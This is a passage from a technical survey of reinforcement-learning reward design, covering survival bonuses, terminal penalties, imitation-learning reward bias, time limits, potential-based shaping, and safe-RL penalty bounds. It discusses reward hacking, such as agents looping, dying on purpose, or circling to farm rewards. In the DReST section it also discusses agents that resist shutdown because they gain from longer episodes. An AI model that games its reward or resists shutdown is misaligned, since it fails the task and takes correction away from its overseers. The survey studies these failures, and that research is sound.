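Reda and colleagues tested survival bonuses on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and loses some for effort, collisions and joints near their limits. It also receives a constant bonus at every step until it falls. They trained it ten times each with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested every policy without the bonus to make the scores comparable. The default bonus of 1 produced by far the best walkers. The robot got stuck falling forward when there was no bonus, since this earns a little reward for speed, and it balanced on the spot when the bonus was 5.

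A rough calculation shows how a larger bonus discourages walking. Suppose that standing is perfectly safe and earns the bonus b, while walking earns an extra v per step but carries a risk q of falling at each step. Walking is the better policy when

(b + v) / (1 − γ(1 − q)) > b / (1 − γ), or q < v(1 − γ) / (γb).

With v = 1 and the discount factor of 0.99 that Reda and colleagues used, the robot should walk if its risk of falling is below 1% per step when b = 1, or below 0.2% when b = 5. A robot that is still learning to walk falls more often than that. A skilled robot might fall less often, and walking would then be the better policy even at b = 5. In that case, the robot that stands still has stopped learning too early.

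Another result in the same paper supports this explanation. When the policy output target joint angles instead of forces, it could easily learn to hold a static pose, and Walker2D often got stuck standing. Training the robot first from a wider range of starting poses and then from the normal ones solved this without any change to the bonus.

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, found the opposite failure in a much simpler system, a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Each step added a penalty for the pendulum's angle from upright and for the motor's effort. The controller multiplied the angle by a single parameter θ to get the motor's force, so the researchers could plot the total penalty against θ. The best value was about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum gently back towards upright.

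They then ended each episode as soon as the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees). Ending episodes early usually speeds up learning, because the agent spends no time in hopeless positions. Here it also created a second low point in the cost, at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over the limit, which stops the costs from accumulating. Optimisation that starts near this point can settle there. The same incentive can lead agents in games to die on purpose.

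The researchers list three remedies: a terminal penalty, a survival bonus, or a formula that turns each cost into a positive reward, such as e^(−a²) for an angle a. They prefer the formula because it leaves no penalty or bonus to tune, but it slowed optimisation in their tests. A reward that is always positive can also make an agent prolong a task that has an end.

### When the agent learns its reward from an expert

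A designer who writes c into a reward function can see its sign. In imitation learning, where an agent learns from examples of an expert's behaviour, the sign can be a by-product of the algorithm. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. One common reward is −log(1 − p), which is never negative, and another is log p, which is never positive. Both give the agent more for steps that look like the expert's, but the first also acts as a hidden survival bonus and the second as a time penalty.

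Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate the hidden bonus with an expert that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Under the positive reward, its steps earn the following:

- The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so p is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.30 (using base-10 logarithms).
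- The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so p is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48.
- The step back from 2 to 1 never occurs in the expert's examples, so it earns almost nothing.

At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour. The agent therefore does better by taking the detour than by imitating the expert, even though the classifier has made no mistake.

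Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when an agent does better by looping forever than by finishing. They assume a perfect classifier that gives a reward of R for each expert action and zero for any other. An agent one step from the goal receives R if it finishes. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, it receives 0, R, 0, R and so on, a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. Looping is at least as good as finishing whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for γ above about 0.618, a range that includes nearly all discount factors used in practice.

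A hidden bonus can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that gave p = 0.5 for every step, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, this agent reached about a third of the expert's score. Without seeing any examples, it beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. Hopper mostly requires staying upright, so a good score on it is weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate.

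*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests for this bias. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until the episode ends after 10 steps, or move to a third state that ends it early. Every step earns +1 in the first test, EarlyTerm+, and −1 in the second, EarlyTerm−. An algorithm that favours long episodes regardless of the task will pass the first test and fail the second.

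The researchers trained three published implementations of GAIL on examples from an optimal policy, with 15 runs of 500,000 steps each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. Because all three are called GAIL, a user who switches software libraries could unknowingly replace an agent that prolongs its episodes with one that ends them early.

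An algorithm that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviours did no better. Its performance ranged from expert to random, because it compared segments of equal length in which every step had the same reward. These comparisons could not show whether that reward was positive or negative, so each agent kept the reward it was randomly initialised with.

The remedy that Kostrikov and colleagues propose is to learn a reward for the time after the episode instead of assuming that it is 0. They add an extra state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and let the classifier judge it like any other. If r_end is the learned reward for being in that state, the return from the final step T becomes

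R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r_end / (1 − γ).

When the expert finishes quickly, the end state looks like expert behaviour, so the agent earns reward for being in it. The test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another, with 600 demonstrations by people in virtual reality. The arm failed completely with the positive reward and the usual zero for the end state, but it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations when the end state's reward was learned.

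Jena and colleagues object that a single end state doesn't distinguish success from failure. In GoToDoor, one of their five small grid worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Episodes can also end in failure in RedBlueDoors and DistShift, while in Empty and DoorKey they end only at the goal. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task, with three training runs per method and 20 test episodes per run.

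| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive: −log(1 − p) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative: log p | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative: p fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned end state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign: log p − log(1 − p) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

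With a constant negative reward, an agent that had no information about the expert solved the Empty task every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor, the same agent tended to open the nearest door. The learned end state did worst where success and failure look alike. Jena and colleagues had predicted this, but they tested their own version of the method, which learned slowly.

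Jena and colleagues call the reward in the last row "neutral" because it can take either sign, but according to Kostrikov and colleagues, the same formula makes agents end episodes early in tasks that require survival. At the start of training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so p is low and nearly all rewards are negative. Jena and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem because all five of their grid worlds have a task to complete.

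A designer who knows whether an episode's end signals success or failure can choose the sign of the per-step reward accordingly. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for a simulated aircraft from comparisons between flights. Such comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the researchers had to choose. For the landing task, they made all rewards negative because termination generally meant success. Their other two tasks had a fixed length, so the sign gave the agent no incentive to prolong or end an episode, and they chose positive rewards, which they found easier to interpret.

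### Why a time limit is not a death

Most training episodes also stop after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000, even if the agent could have continued. If the code records this time limit as a true ending, the algorithm implicitly values all future rewards at zero. Suppose a robot earns +1 per step at γ = 0.99 and never falls. Without the limit, its discounted future rewards always total 100, but the target for its last step before the limit is only 1. Most agents don't observe how many steps remain, so the algorithm receives a target near 100 for a posture in the middle of an episode and 1 for the same posture at the end. Its estimate settles between the two.

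With a time penalty, the error has the opposite sign. If an agent receives −0.1 per step and never finds the exit, its future return is −10, but at the last step before the limit that return appears to be only −0.1, so aimless wandering looks better than it is.

Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the last state to the target when time runs out. This means leaving I at 1 in that case and setting it to 0 only when the agent dies. Reda and colleagues tested this correction on simulated robots with a limit of 1,000 steps. The correction helped most with Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often than robots that fall over.

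Pardo and colleagues note that agents often perform fairly well without the correction, for example when limits are so long that agents rarely reach them or when the agent can infer the time from its observations. They add that the method applies to any interruption made for convenience, such as stopping an episode once the agent enters a state whose value it has already learned well. The reverse mistake, recording a crash as a time limit, is more dangerous for an agent that can die, because the algorithm then counts estimated future rewards that the agent can't collect.

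### Rewards for indifference to episode length

All these methods leave the agent with a preference about how long its episode lasts. Some researchers want to remove that preference, because an agent that gains from a longer episode has a reason to resist being shut down. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward for this purpose called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). It encourages an agent to choose at random between short and long episodes, but to do as well as possible at whichever length it chooses.

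The agent plays the same small grid world many times in a series, without being able to tell one run from another. In run i, collecting a coin of value C earns

βⁿ⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ᐟᵏ × C/m.

Here β is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The first factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

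Suppose there are two possible lengths, β is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first four runs. In the fifth run, the factor is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long run and 0.9⁻² = 1.23 for a short one. The agent would earn most by alternating, but it can't remember its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under this reward chooses each length with probability 0.5 and collects as much as possible at each length.

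In the researchers' main example, a run lasts 4 steps unless the agent presses a button that adds 4 more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, for 131,072 runs each. The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time and took the 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the 3 when they did and the 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, so the researchers conclude that the "shutdownability tax" is small.

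In a realistic task, the right value of m may be unknown. To test how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100, keeping the other at 1. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain choice. The entropy stayed above 0.5 when the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This is a loose standard, since an agent that picks one length 89% of the time has an entropy of 0.5.

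These agents stored their policies in simple tables. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used DReST to train agents with neural networks and to fine-tune two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report in the abstract that the trained agents generalised to being neutral and useful.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) raises the main objection, arguing that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that existing arguments for the danger need substantial further assumptions and evidence to justify it. Thornley and colleagues instead count the extra training, and they define usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collects at the length it has chosen. By that measure, both kinds of agent in the example score close to 1. But the ordinary agent collects 3 coins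 per run, while the DReST agent averages 2.5, which is 17% less. If the long run offered 10 coins and the short one 1, an agent that split its runs evenly between them would collect 45% less than one that always chose the long run.

Thornley and colleagues chose their definition because a measure that counted all coins would reward agents for preferring longer runs. They also argue that the random choice is a feature of training and that agents in the real world would not quit at random. In the real world, an agent can usually only change the probability of being shut down at various times, and they expect that a neutral agent would give up nothing to do so. They describe this step of the argument as somewhat speculative, and their first experiments did not test it.

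Even if the argument is right, this kind of neutrality would be a problem for the arena agent. If being killed counts as another way for an episode to end, an agent that won't give up anything to delay the end would not take a detour around an armed opponent. A designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown but avoid enemy fire would need a reward that distinguishes between the two.

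## How large a penalty for failure has to be

With a time penalty of 0.1 per step, the terminal penalty D had to exceed 2.7 or 10, depending on whether the arena agent could find the exit. Those thresholds hold for one set of rewards. A designer would find it more useful to have a rule that gives, for any task, a penalty large enough to make every optimal policy avoid death whenever it can. Such a rule exists if the agent's actions have predictable results. If chance plays a part, the rule needs further conditions, and sometimes no finite penalty is enough.

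### When actions have predictable results

An agent's failure can become inevitable some time before it happens. For example, a car may be going too fast for any action to prevent it from hitting a pedestrian ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such states irrecoverable and assumes that failure follows within H steps of entering one.

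Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that an agent that has failed pays C at every step forever. After an unsafe action, the agent can collect r_max for at most H steps before the payments start, so its return is at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ) even if every step pays the minimum. The safe action is certain to be better if this second amount is larger than the first, which means that

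**C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.**

Paying C at every step forever is equivalent to paying C/(1 − γ) once, at the moment of failure, which turns C into a terminal penalty D. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the thresholds are:

| Steps until failure (H) | Most the agent can collect first | Present value of 1 point of penalty | Cost per step (C) | One-off penalty (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
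| 10 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,120 |

A slow failure gives the agent more time to collect rewards and also shrinks the penalty's present value. A penalty of 100 can therefore be too small, even though no agent in this example can ever earn more than 100 points. It is almost ten times the threshold when failure takes 10 steps, but below the threshold when failure takes 100.

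The threshold also depends on where the rewards lie relative to zero. Subtracting 1 from every reward raises each one-off penalty in the table by 100, which matches Martin and colleagues' argument about shifted rewards. Raising the lowest reward reduces the penalty needed. If rewards lie between 0.1 and 1 and failure takes at most 10 steps, the agent needs no penalty, because staying alive is worth at least 10 and the unsafe route is worth at most 9.6.

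The bound assumes the highest possible reward for an agent that is certain to fail and the lowest possible reward for one that stays safe, so most tasks need a smaller penalty. Thomas and colleagues used it in an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, simulates 10 steps ahead and recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They tested the algorithm on simulated robots, after removing any survival bonuses so that the task reward would not already favor safety. It earned rewards comparable to those of several other safe learning methods, with far fewer failures. The designer still has to guess H, and a robot that takes longer than H to fall could need a much larger C.

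### Slow failures and larger penalties

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a designer who doesn't know the threshold can choose a huge penalty without harming the optimal policy. Under their assumptions, a finite threshold always exists. Above it, every optimal policy avoids failure from any state where that is possible, and gets as high a return as any policy that never fails. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so increasing D leaves its return unchanged and can only lower the returns of policies that might fail.

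They illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the losses stop. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks. Suppose that it starts at the near edge, crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and falling takes T. Rewards shrink by a factor of e^(−1/τ) per unit of time, so a larger τ means a more far-sighted agent. The robot stays on the shelf if

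D > τ(2 − e^(−5/τ))e^(T/τ) − τ.

With τ = 1, a fall that lasts 1 unit of time requires a penalty above 4.4, and a fall that lasts 5 units requires one above 295. The exponential term makes the threshold grow very quickly when failure is slow relative to the robot's horizon. For a more short-sighted robot, with τ = 0.2, the threshold is 59 even for the 1-unit fall. Making the robot more far-sighted lowers the threshold only up to a point. At τ = 100 the threshold for the 1-unit fall is 5.9, higher than at τ = 1, because the robot gives more weight to the losses it will suffer while crossing the shelf.

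The rest of the reward function can also raise the penalty required. Massiani and colleagues calculated optimal policies for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the satellite earned 1 point only for resting at its target position, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned the point anywhere near that position, at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because the satellite could collect points while moving too fast to avoid failure. With their discount factor of 0.6, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 2.5, so the required penalty was over 40 times as large as everything the satellite could earn. A reward function that instead penalised high speeds and thruster use required a penalty of 136, because it made some safe states less attractive than states where failure was unavoidable.

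One remedy is to penalise failure earlier. Massiani and colleagues recommend applying the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable. For a walking robot, that would mean applying D when it tips past the point of recovery instead of when it hits the ground. Fewer steps would then pass between the mistake and the penalty, so discounting would shrink the penalty less.

The proof assumes that actions have deterministic results, that rewards are bounded and that once failure is inevitable, it happens within a limited time. It also concerns exact optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty gives the same guarantee for policies stored in neural networks, and they note that a very large penalty may hinder exploration.

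### When any action might be fatal

Determinism matters most because it means that an action either dooms the agent or leaves it with a way to survive for certain. In the arena, however, each attack has some probability q of killing the agent. The agent's break-even risk, K/(K + D + γV), shrinks as D grows but never reaches zero, so an agent with K = 1 and D = 1,000 will still attack if the risk is 0.05%. If it makes 1,000 such attacks without discounting, its probability of dying is 39%.

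A larger penalty can still make the agent choose the safer of two given policies. Suppose that the riskier policy earns ΔR more from everything except the penalty, and that its probability of death is higher by ΔP. Without discounting, the safer policy is better when

**D > ΔR/ΔP.**

With M = 100, K = 10 and no per-step reward, the courier earns 90 before penalties and dies in 20% of episodes, while the hider earns nothing and dies in 2%. The hider is therefore better once D exceeds 90/0.18 = 500. If the hider died in 19% of episodes, the threshold would be 9,000, because giving up the same reward would reduce the risk of death by only one percentage point. A penalty that works for every task has to allow for the largest possible ΔR and the smallest possible ΔP.

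Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn this idea into a formula. They consider undiscounted tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal and some of the states that end the episode are unsafe. For them, a safe policy is one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible from every starting state. Their "Minmax penalty", written as a negative reward, is

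(R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability,

or R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. The diameter is the largest average number of steps that a policy can take to end the episode, counting only policies that are sure to end it. Range times diameter therefore limits how much more one policy can earn than another.

Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference between their probabilities of ending safely from any one state. Controllability is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. It is 0 if nothing the agent does affects its safety. Taken literally, the formula also gives 0 whenever two different routes are equally safe, so it only makes sense if such pairs count as one policy, as they do in the researchers' own example.

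### A chain of four states

That example has a start, a trap, a corridor and a goal. From the start, the first action leads to the corridor with probability 1 − p and to the trap with probability p, and the second action swaps these probabilities. From the corridor, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent in the corridor. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that entering the trap incurs the penalty instead.

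If p = 0, the agent needs two steps to reach the goal and only one to reach the trap. It therefore chooses the trap unless the penalty is greater than 2. The formula also gives 2, since the reward range is 1, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1.

When p is between 0 and 0.5, the formula gives a larger penalty than is necessary. Going through the corridor lowers the return by 1 + 1/(1 − p) on average, so the agent prefers the first action once the penalty exceeds that amount. The formula gives 2/(1 − 2p), because the diameter is still 2 but the controllability is 1 − 2p.

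| Slip probability (p) | Penalty needed in this task | Penalty needed for the worst rewards between −1 and 0 | Minmax formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.96 | 27.5 | 100 |

Nangue Tasse and colleagues present a theorem in two parts. The first is that a penalty larger than the formula's makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the other rewards are within the range. The second is that with any smaller penalty the optimal policy is unsafe, again for all rewards. The table contradicts the second part, because a penalty of 3 is enough at p = 0.4, where the formula gives 10. Their own plot for the chain is also evidence against it. When p was close to 0.5, a penalty based on controllability alone was smaller than the Minmax penalty but still produced safe policies.

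The formula also gives a larger penalty than a guarantee across tasks requires. The third column uses the rewards that most favour the trap, which subtract 1 for entering the corridor by the first action and nothing for entering it by the second. Even with these rewards, a penalty of 4.67 is enough at p = 0.4. The formula gives a larger value because it combines the largest conceivable difference in reward with the smallest difference in risk, which may come from different pairs of policies.

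The later *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a revised version, corrects this. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task's rewards. Diameter and controllability now give only a lower and an upper bound on this penalty. The paper also proves that calculating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does so efficiently in general.

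### Estimating the penalty during training

An agent that doesn't know its environment can't calculate the diameter or the controllability. The 2023 version of ROSARL replaces them with quantities that most learning algorithms already estimate:

- The agent keeps track of the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state it visited. All four start at 0.
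- It sets the penalty to the lowest value minus the highest, or to the lowest reward if that is lower.
- Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it learns from this penalty instead of the reward it actually received.

The rule uses the difference between the highest and lowest values in place of the range of rewards times the diameter. It leaves out controllability, but each accident partly makes up for this by lowering the estimated value of the states that led to it, which makes the next penalty larger.

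A rough calculation gives the penalty D at which this process settles. Let v be the value of the best state, and suppose that the most dangerous state the agent visits kills it with probability q and is otherwise worth nothing. That state's value is −qD, so the rule sets D = v + qD, which gives D = v/(1 − q). The penalty is twice v if the risk is 50% and ten times v if it is 90%. If the agent kept entering states where death was certain, the penalty would grow without limit.

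The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), keeps essentially the same rule. It sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

The 2023 experiments began with a small grid in which the agent had to walk around a wall to a goal without entering lava. It earned 1 at the goal, lost 0.1 per step and had a 25% chance of moving at random. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers varied the chance of a random move from 0 to 50%, the agent learned larger penalties and took longer, safer routes in the noisier grids. It still fell into the lava more often in those grids because it started right beside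 the lava.

A harder test used a simulated robot task from Safety Gym, in which the robot had to reach a goal among several hazards. The researchers changed the task so that touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They added the estimated penalty to a standard algorithm, TRPO, and compared this version with plain TRPO and with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms designed to keep a separate safety cost below a limit, which was set to zero. They trained each algorithm ten times. The three comparison algorithms learned fast, risky routes that often ended in a collision. The version with the estimated penalty collided far less often and still learned to reach the goal, but it earned lower returns.

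This is good evidence that −1 was too small, but weaker evidence for the estimation rule, because the comparison didn't include plain TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, which might have done as well. The advantage also depended on collisions ending the episode. In the original version of the task, where the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, the method still had fewer violations than the others but struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards.

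### Risks that can be made as small as the agent likes

The smallest difference in risk, which ROSARL calls controllability, reappears in a theorem about human oversight. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study an AI agent that can act alone or ask for help, and a person who can trust it or check its action. Both receive the same reward, which subtracts a cost for asking, a cost for checking and a penalty for each unsafe action. Overman and Bayati assume that every policy that isn't perfectly safe has at least a probability η of ever taking an unsafe action. They conclude that all optimal policies are safe if

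penalty > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η).

A safe policy loses at most c_ask + c_over in reward at each step, for a total of at most (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ). An unsafe policy incurs the penalty with probability at least η, so the threshold for the penalty is that total divided by η. If c_ask and c_over are both 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the threshold is 20 when η is 1 and 20,000 when η is 0.001.

The proof does not discount the penalty, as if an unsafe action always came immediately. If the action can come up to H steps later, discounting can shrink the penalty to γᴴ times its full value, so the threshold has to be divided by γᴴ. For a delay of 100 steps at γ = 0.99, this makes the threshold 2.7 times as large. The theorem therefore needs a limit on delay, like the one Thomas and colleagues assume, as well as the gap in probability.

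The gap exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions and policies don't randomise, because there are then finitely many policies, and one of them has the smallest non-zero risk. Randomising can remove the gap, because an agent could take a dangerous action with a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The result still holds, because at least one optimal policy never randomises and the others mix only equally good actions.

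Continuous choices are a greater problem. Suppose the arena agent can decide how closely to pass an armed opponent, and a closer path saves time. Let a path with a risk q of death earn an extra 10√q, so that the first small risks bring the largest gains, and ignore future rewards. The agent maximises 10√q − Dq, and the best choice is

q = 25/D².

With D = 50, the agent accepts a 1% risk of death, and with D = 500, a 0.01% risk. No finite penalty brings the risk to zero, although a large one makes it negligible. If the extra reward were 10q instead, any D above 10 would make the agent choose no risk. A finite penalty is enough to eliminate the risk if the reward gained per unit of risk stays below some limit as the risk approaches zero.

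If a designer is willing to accept some risk of failure, there may also be no penalty that reliably produces exactly that amount. Massiani and colleagues describe an agent with two actions, a safe one that earns nothing and a fatal one that earns a reward. The designer is willing to let the agent choose the fatal action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal agent always chooses the fatal action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, all mixtures of the two actions are equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the 10% the designer wanted. Methods that directly limit the probability of failure address this case.

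### Penalising the dangerous action

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid the search for a large enough penalty by penalizing the agent for proposing a dangerous action instead of for dying. Their method, SAILR, starts with a reasonably safe backup policy. During training, it estimates how much each proposed action would raise the probability of failure compared with the backup. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the backup takes over, and the agent receives a negative reward and learns as though its episode had ended there.

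In this setup, any penalty greater than zero is enough. Ordinary rewards are never negative, and every state has at least one action that doesn't trigger the backup. The agent can therefore always avoid the penalty, and an optimal policy never triggers the backup. Because the penalty has no delay and the lowest reward is 0, the bound from Thomas and colleagues also requires only that C exceed 0.

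The result depends on the agent always having an acceptable action. Wagener and colleagues show that if the agent can reach a state in which every action incurs the penalty, no finite penalty is sure to keep it away, because the rewards it collects on the way can make up for the penalty. As in the slow failure, the agent collects the rewards first and the later penalty is discounted.

SAILR removes the need to choose a penalty, but it requires a way to judge which actions are dangerous. It guarantees that the final policy will be about as safe as the backup, allowing for errors in the risk estimates, the threshold and the training. The agent may also earn less reward than it could, and the size of the loss depends on how often the best policy would have triggered the backup.

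### Survival at the expense of the task

A penalty large enough to put survival first may also stop the agent from completing the task. In a deterministic world, this happens only if no safe policy can complete the task. If one can, the agent can succeed without risk, and once its policy is safe, a larger penalty changes nothing. In a stochastic world, the policy with the lowest probability of death may be one that never attempts the task.

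ROSARL's definition of safety ranks policies only by their probability of failure, so it would count the hider as safer than the courier. The theory excludes agents that hide forever, because it assumes that never finishing gives an infinitely negative return. In practice, episodes have a time limit, so an agent can hide until time runs out. The 2024 version explicitly puts safety first, describing agents that solve the task "when doing so does not compromise safety". Nangue Tasse and colleagues had already described their agents as very risk-averse. They suggest using a fraction of the Minmax penalty for less serious failures, such as breaking a vase as opposed to hitting a baby.

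Massiani and colleagues expect a similar problem when random disturbances make it impossible to rule out failure. They expect that penalising failure would then make the agent worse at its task, so they recommend setting a limit on risk instead.

If D exceeds 500, the arena agent hides to lower its risk of death and never delivers the package.

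## Rewards for kills and other intermediate gains

Designers often try to stop an agent from hiding by rewarding intermediate gains such as kills, damage dealt or items collected. The agent encounters these events long before it first completes the task, so it has something to learn from.

In the video game Dota 2, an agent may wait a long time for the final reward. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, each defend a base, and the game ends when one team destroys the other's main building. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019 and made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. The paper's smaller baseline experiments used a discount factor with a horizon of 180 seconds, at which a victory 45 minutes away is worth less than a millionth of its full value. The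 main training run eventually used a horizon of 840 seconds, at which the same victory is worth 4%. Early in a game, nearly all the discounted reward such an agent can expect therefore comes from intermediate rewards.

An agent may pursue these rewards instead of the goal. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that earns more from touching the ball repeatedly than from scoring. They also describe a robot that must ride a bicycle to a distant goal and earns an extra reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. The balancing reward increases the continuation value V, so the robot has more to lose by falling and becomes too cautious to finish.

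*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a similar result from a 1998 experiment. The designers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's simplified version is a row of positions in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding 3 for each step towards the goal makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth −1. Without discounting, an agent that keeps stepping forward and back gains 1 point per round trip and can eventually collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back removes the incentive to do this.

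### Shaping that leaves the task unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward

**F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).**

They proved that adding this reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged unless the designer knows more about the environment.

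The proof is easiest to follow for a single episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up F over an episode of N steps. The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy, so it can't affect how policies rank. The potential of the final state, Φ(s_N), depends on what the agent did and can change the ranking, so Grześ requires it to be zero wherever an episode ends.

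Grześ's counterexample has two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the worse ending brings 1,000γ and the better one 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward F to zero on the last step, but he now rejects this because the same difference in potential could exist one step before the end.

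The two endings may be death and success. Suppose the arena agent has a potential that rises from 0 at the entrance to 60 just before the exit, and the designer forgets to set it to zero at death. An agent killed at the exit then keeps the 60 points. These outweigh a terminal penalty D of 50, so with no discounting the agent scores 10 points more than one that stays at the entrance.

Grześ applies the same rule when a time limit stops an episode. This is correct if the algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending. If the algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for limits that aren't part of the task, the potential should keep its normal value. This is because shaping has already lowered the learned value of that state by Φ(s′), and the γΦ(s′) term in the final shaping reward makes up the difference.

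Shaping can also mislead several agents at once. Grześ describes a two-step game in which two agents jointly reach an outcome worth 10, 9 or −10. A plan that leads to −10 is normally unstable, because one of the agents could do better by changing its choice. With a large enough potential on that final state, neither agent gains by deviating, so the plan becomes stable.

The rule also holds for vectors of rewards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, addresses this setting. If each objective has its own potential and all potentials are zero at the end, every policy's return on a given objective shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies under any weighted sum of the objectives stays the same.

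### A kill reward the agent has to give back

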